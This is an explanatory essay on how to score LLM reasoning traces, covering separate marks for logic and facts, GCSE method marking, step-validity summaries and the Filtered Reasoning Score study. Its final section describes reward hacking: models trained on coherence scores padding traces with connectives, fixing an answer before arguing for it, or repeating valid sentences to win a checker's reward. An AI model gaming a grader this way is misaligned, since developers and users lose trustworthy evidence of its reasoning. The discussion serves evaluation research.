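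## Should they be scored separately, and how?

In a formal proof, checking the steps is already separate from checking the statement. For ordinary traces, graders can give one mark for the whole trace, separate marks for structure and content, or a mark for the answer alone. On balance, separate marks for structure and content are better, because a developer can combine them later but couldn't recover them from a single mark.

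### What a single mark hides

Nwadike and colleagues base their case on debugging. A model may get an answer right by recalling it, by completing a familiar pattern or by working it out, and accuracy doesn't show which. In their example, a model that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K may have to reason about the next one, while a model that has seen 10,000 may only have to continue the pattern. Nwadike and colleagues therefore rank claims about reasoning by the evidence for them. At level 0 researchers report only answers, at level 1 they also publish traces without testing them, and at level 2 they check the steps.

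This is a good argument for marking the trace separately from the answer. It doesn't show that the trace needs two marks, since the paper's validity label covers both wrong calculations and bad inferences.

Lee and Hockenmaier give a reason for the further split. If skill at finding one kind of error doesn't carry over to another, a test that puts both in the same category can mislead. Suppose checker A catches 90% of false statements and 30% of non sequiturs, while checker B catches 60% of each. If false statements make up 80% of the errors in a test and non sequiturs the rest, A catches 78% overall, more than B's 60%. If the proportions are reversed, A catches only 42%. A developer who sees only the totals can't tell that the mix of errors determined which checker scored higher.

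Separate scores also help a developer decide what to fix first, such as how the model reads questions or how it connects steps. They are only a guide, because the kind of fault doesn't establish its cause and some fixes help with both kinds.

### The case for one score

Any error in a proof invalidates it, and someone who wants to rely on the conclusion doesn't much care whether the cause was a false lemma or a missing case. Annotators also agree more easily on one broad label than on two separate marks. If two annotators agree on each mark for 90% of steps, and their disagreements on the two marks are independent, they agree on both for only 81%. Finally, reinforcement learning needs a single number as its reward.

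The first and last of these are reasons to calculate a combined score, but not to discard the separate ones. Poor agreement between annotators is a more serious problem, because two unreliable marks may be less useful than one reliable mark. Yeadon and colleagues had good reason to drop their coherence labels, since nearly every trace got the same one. Before paying for separate labels, a team can test them on a small sample, and use the joint label if its annotators can't tell the two kinds of fault apart.

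### The case for scoring answers alone

Answers are easy to check, and training on them works. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues note that process reward models have "taken a back seat" since the success of DeepSeek-R1, which learned largely from rewards for right answers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. In the same article, AI researcher Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute draws a comparison with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows what statistical associations AlphaFold relies on, she says, but they seem to work.

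This argument is strong when someone can check the answer. Mitchell's own reservation is that people want the right answer for the right reason, so that they can trust a system where checking is harder. Sometimes the steps are also part of the answer people need. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and the valuable result was the proof, because a one-line verdict would have been of little use to mathematicians.

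### Should anyone read traces as reasoning?

Kambhampati and colleagues object to scoring reasoning at all. They accept that the text before an answer helps the model and sometimes makes sense to a reader. But they argue that the text can help without making sense, so a reader shouldn't treat it as evidence that the answer is trustworthy.

Kambhampati and colleagues draw part of their evidence from the maze experiments in *Beyond Semantics*. Models trained on a mixture of correct traces and traces from other mazes did worse than models trained entirely on either kind. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than the meaning of the text. Reinforcement learning then made the solutions more accurate without making the traces more valid. They also describe a study in which people saw answers they couldn't verify. People were more likely to accept a wrong answer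 when they also saw a trace or a summary of the trace than when they saw the answer alone. They recommend verifying the solution instead.

The maze models are small and specialised, and the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that negative findings, especially on smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems. Nwadike and colleagues answer the objection that a trace may not reflect the model's computation by proposing to measure how well it does and try to improve it. Their intervention faithfulness rate is the share of deliberate changes to important steps that alter the answer as expected. If a researcher changes "4 × 3 = 12" to "4 × 3 = 13" in Ana's trace, a model that relies on the trace should answer 7 dollars. If six of eight such changes have the expected effect, the rate is 0.75.

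The objection matters much less for a proof or a worked solution, where the reader relies on the text itself. Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar exception for calls to software tools, because something outside the model has to interpret them.

Outsiders can't score the raw traces of reasoning models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because the companies don't publish them. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A coherence score for such a summary partly reflects how the people and the model rewrote it.

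### How examiners mark working

School examiners already score method and accuracy separately. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2H Higher Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) covers an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. It gives method marks for a correct method that could lead to the right answer, accuracy marks for a result that follows from a correct method, and follow-through marks for correct working after an earlier mistake.

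One question leads to the equation x² − 3x − 10 = 6x. In a sample response, the student rearranges this as x² + 3x − 10 = 0 instead of x² − 9x − 10 = 0, then correctly factorises the wrong equation into (x + 5)(x − 2) = 0. The examiner awards the first method mark for expanding the brackets, withholds the second because the rearrangement is wrong, and awards the third for factorising. The student would also lose the accuracy mark, leaving two marks out of four.

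Follow-through has limits. The student couldn't earn the third mark by solving x² − 3x − 10 = 0, which leaves out the 6x. In a cumulative frequency question, examiners accept a graph of the student's own wrong totals only if the totals keep increasing, as running totals should.

AQA's other rules would treat the pens traces in different ways:

- A student who misreads a number loses only accuracy marks, up to a maximum of two, so the misread price would cost nothing for method.
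- If a student replaces crossed-out work, the examiner ignores the old version. A trace that corrects 11 to 12 would lose nothing.
- An examiner who is unsure whether an answer came from a wrong method gives the student the benefit of the doubt, but penalises the student if there is no doubt. The even-number trace, which states its bad reason openly, would probably lose marks.
- A right answer generally gets full marks unless the question asks for working, so the bare answer would too.

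The last rule suits an exam meant to reward what pupils can do, but it would be bad for an auditor, who wants to know whether the answer has any support.

Evidence on marker agreement is encouraging for mathematics, but indirect. Pearson, another examination board, reports in *Evidence highlights* 96–98% agreement in more than 200,000 quality checks on its GCSE mathematics marking in June 2018. *Marking consistency metrics*, a study by England's examinations regulator, estimates that a candidate's probability of receiving the "definitive" grade ranges from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature.

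Neither source reports how often examiners agree on method marks alone. Examiners can also agree on a grade while disagreeing on individual marks, because a grade covers a range of totals. Unlike most trace annotators, examiners work from a scheme written for each question, analyse real scripts before they start, and refer unusual answers to a lead examiner. Separate marking is therefore workable in mathematics with a lot of preparation, but the English figure suggests that it will be much harder for open-ended arguments.

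### Separate marks for the pens traces

A similar scheme for reasoning traces could work as follows:

1. List what each step cites, which may be the question, earlier steps or nothing.
2. Mark whether the step follows from what it cites, even if the cited step is false.
3. Mark whether the step is true to the problem.
4. If a false step follows correctly from an earlier false step, flag it as inherited and don't count it as a new fault.
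5. Flag any step that the answer doesn't depend on.
6. Mark the answer separately.

A step that only restates the question contains no inference, so it gets no mark under rule 2. A step that uses the right numbers and operation but gets the arithmetic wrong, such as "4 × 3 = 11", fails only under rule 3, so the error isn't counted twice.

The rules matter most when one trace has several faults, as in the earlier example that combines the misread price with an appeal to an even number:

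| Step | Cites | Follows? | True? | Inherited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pen costs 2 dollars. | The question | No inference | No | No |
| The four pens cost 8 dollars. | The question, step 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 is even, so the change is 12 dollars. | Step 2 | No | No | No |

The last step is false, but its falsehood isn't inherited, because nothing about the change follows from 8 being even.

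Here are the results for the six original traces:

| Trace | Steps | Don't follow | Newly false | Inherited | Unused | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Misread price | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Wrong |
| Even number | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Bare answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Cancelling slips | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Cents | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Right |

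The coin conversions pass both main marks, and only the flag for unused steps identifies them. That flag isn't a penalty in itself, because an abandoned attempt can be sensible exploration. The even-number trace and the bare answer have the same counts except for length, so a grader who needs to tell a bad reason from a missing one also has to record which it is.

### Minimum, product or average

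Nwadike and colleagues propose two ways of summarising yes-or-no marks. The step validity rate is the share of valid steps in each trace, averaged over all traces. The verified solution rate multiplies the marks within each trace, so a trace counts only if every step is valid.

If a step counts as valid when it follows from what came before and introduces no new falsehood, the shares of valid steps in the six pens traces are 4/4, 3/4, 1/2, 0/1, 1/3 and 5/5. The step validity rate, which is the average of these shares, is 60%. Although 83% of the answers are right, the verified solution rate is 33%, because only the sound trace and the one about cents pass completely. Counting inherited errors as invalid would lower the step validity rate to 51% for the same traces.

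With yes-or-no marks, the minimum and the product are the same. They differ when a checker gives each step a score between 0 and 1, as these illustrative scores show:

| Trace | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Cents | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Bare answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
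| Even number | 0.95, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Misread price | 0.30, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

The minimum ranks the traces in the order shown. The product puts the bare answer first because it has only one step in which to lose points. The average puts the misread price third, ahead of two traces with the right answer, because three good steps dilute the bad one.

These effects are much larger in long traces. QwQ's traces average about 456 steps. If every step in a trace of that length scored 0.99, the product would be about 0.01. If one step scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the average would still be 0.998. The minimum avoids both problems, but it depends entirely on the checker's lowest score, which may be a mistake.

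### A rubric with four criteria

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored nine open models on six benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini judged the traces from 1 to 5 on four criteria adapted from Lee and Hockenmaier. Factuality keeps its earlier meaning, utility also covers correct calculation, and coherence means that the steps flow smoothly. The fourth criterion, which the paper calls faithfulness, penalises contradictions and unjustified leaps, so it is closer to validity.

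The reasoning score of a trace is the average of the four marks, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = ¼ Σ (mark − 1) / 4

Each model wrote 16 traces per problem. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average reasoning score, out of 100, for a sample from the 10% of traces in which the model was most confident. Pathak and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the least likely tokens in each trace.

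The new score distinguished between models with the same accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 both answered 63.6% of MATH problems correctly, but the distilled model scored 94.0 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 77.5. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest accuracy across the six benchmarks but came seventh on the new score.

However, a low score can mean either that a model reasons badly or that it is most confident when it reasons badly. Phi-4-Reasoning came first when the judge marked randomly chosen traces, and sixth when it marked confident ones. Many of the confident traces reached the right answer and then became repetitive. In one, the model correctly divides 249 pages by 3 days to get 83 pages a day, then repeats its final answer for about 8,600 characters. The judge gave this trace 5 for factuality, 2 for faithfulness, and 1 each for utility and coherence,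 which gives a combined score of 5/16, or 0.31. A trace with marks of 2, 3, 2 and 2 would get the same combined score for different faults.

Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility were almost interchangeable, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. Factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. This supports keeping at least two scores, one for logic and one for facts, and gives little reason to report four. An equal average of the four marks also gives logic three-quarters of the weight, because three of the four fall on that side.

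The rubric may have produced some of this pattern. Three of its four criteria penalise overlapping faults, such as leaps, missing links and circular logic, and the same judge scores all four at once while seeing the correct answer. The split also differs from the one between structure and content, because the rubric counts calculation errors under utility.

Human annotators gave marks within one point of the judge's in 78% of comparisons, but two graders who chose marks from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 is better evidence that the judge and the annotators agreed. Only one person marked each trace, so the study couldn't measure how well people agreed with one another.

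### Which scores for which use

A developer choosing between answers mainly needs to know which is most likely to be right. Checking the answer directly is best where possible, and otherwise a score for utility is more relevant than one for structure. The model's confidence is a risky substitute if people will also read the reasoning. In a test by Pathak and colleagues, choosing the most confident trace instead of a random one raised the average reasoning score of the smallest DeepSeek model by 0.076 but lowered Phi-4-Reasoning's by 0.134.

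An auditor needs to see the marks side by side, with the location of each fault, because an average would hide the one step that matters. The auditor should also keep abandoned steps, which a grader of the final argument could ignore, and test whether the trace influences the answer. For proofs, the verified solution rate is the right summary because one bad step is enough to reject a proof.

Grading for teaching should be closer to the examination rules. A pupil who misreads a price but reasons well from it should be told about one mistake, not three. But when a reasoning trace is used as a worked example, a correct answer alone shouldn't earn full marks as it does under those rules, because the pupil needs to see the working.

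Training needs one reward, but the developer can still log its parts. If the total rises, the developer can then see whether the model is making fewer false statements, connecting its steps better or only getting more answers right. Logging the parts is worthwhile because, in a small experiment by Palandye and colleagues, a reward for correct steps produced more contradictions.

Cost is a weaker objection to grading traces than it used to be, although reliable human labels are still expensive. Pathak and colleagues paid about $12 to have 13,500 traces judged, roughly a tenth of a cent each. Marking every step costs more. A judge that rereads a 456-step trace from the start for each step processes about 228 times as much text as it would in one reading. Giving the judge only each step and its premises avoids most of this rereading, but a model first has to find the premises.

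### Learning to sound coherent

A model trained on a coherence score may learn to do whatever raises the score. It could add words such as "therefore", leave out expressions of doubt, or choose an answer before writing a tidy argument for it. For example, it might write "Since Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each, it follows that her change is 8 dollars." This sounds better than the bare answer, but it omits the 20-dollar note and both calculations.

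Some existing scorers reward bad habits. When Pathak and colleagues applied Math-Shepherd's checker to all the traces on four mathematics benchmarks, it ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first despite the model's repetition, because each repeated sentence was valid on its own. A model trained against that checker could earn reward by repeating itself. Using Kim and Yang's structural score as the only reward produced very short traces instead.

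Pathak and colleagues present their score as a way to evaluate models, not as a reward, and warn that developers could game it. They also suggest that it might become a training target, but they haven't tested this. Until someone does, a developer who rewards coherence should also use a second scorer that plays no part in training, preferably a program or human graders, and include tests such as the even-number trace. If the trained score rises and the second one doesn't, the model has probably learned the style of a good argument. That could be worse than no improvement, because people who see a trace are more likely to accept a wrong answer.
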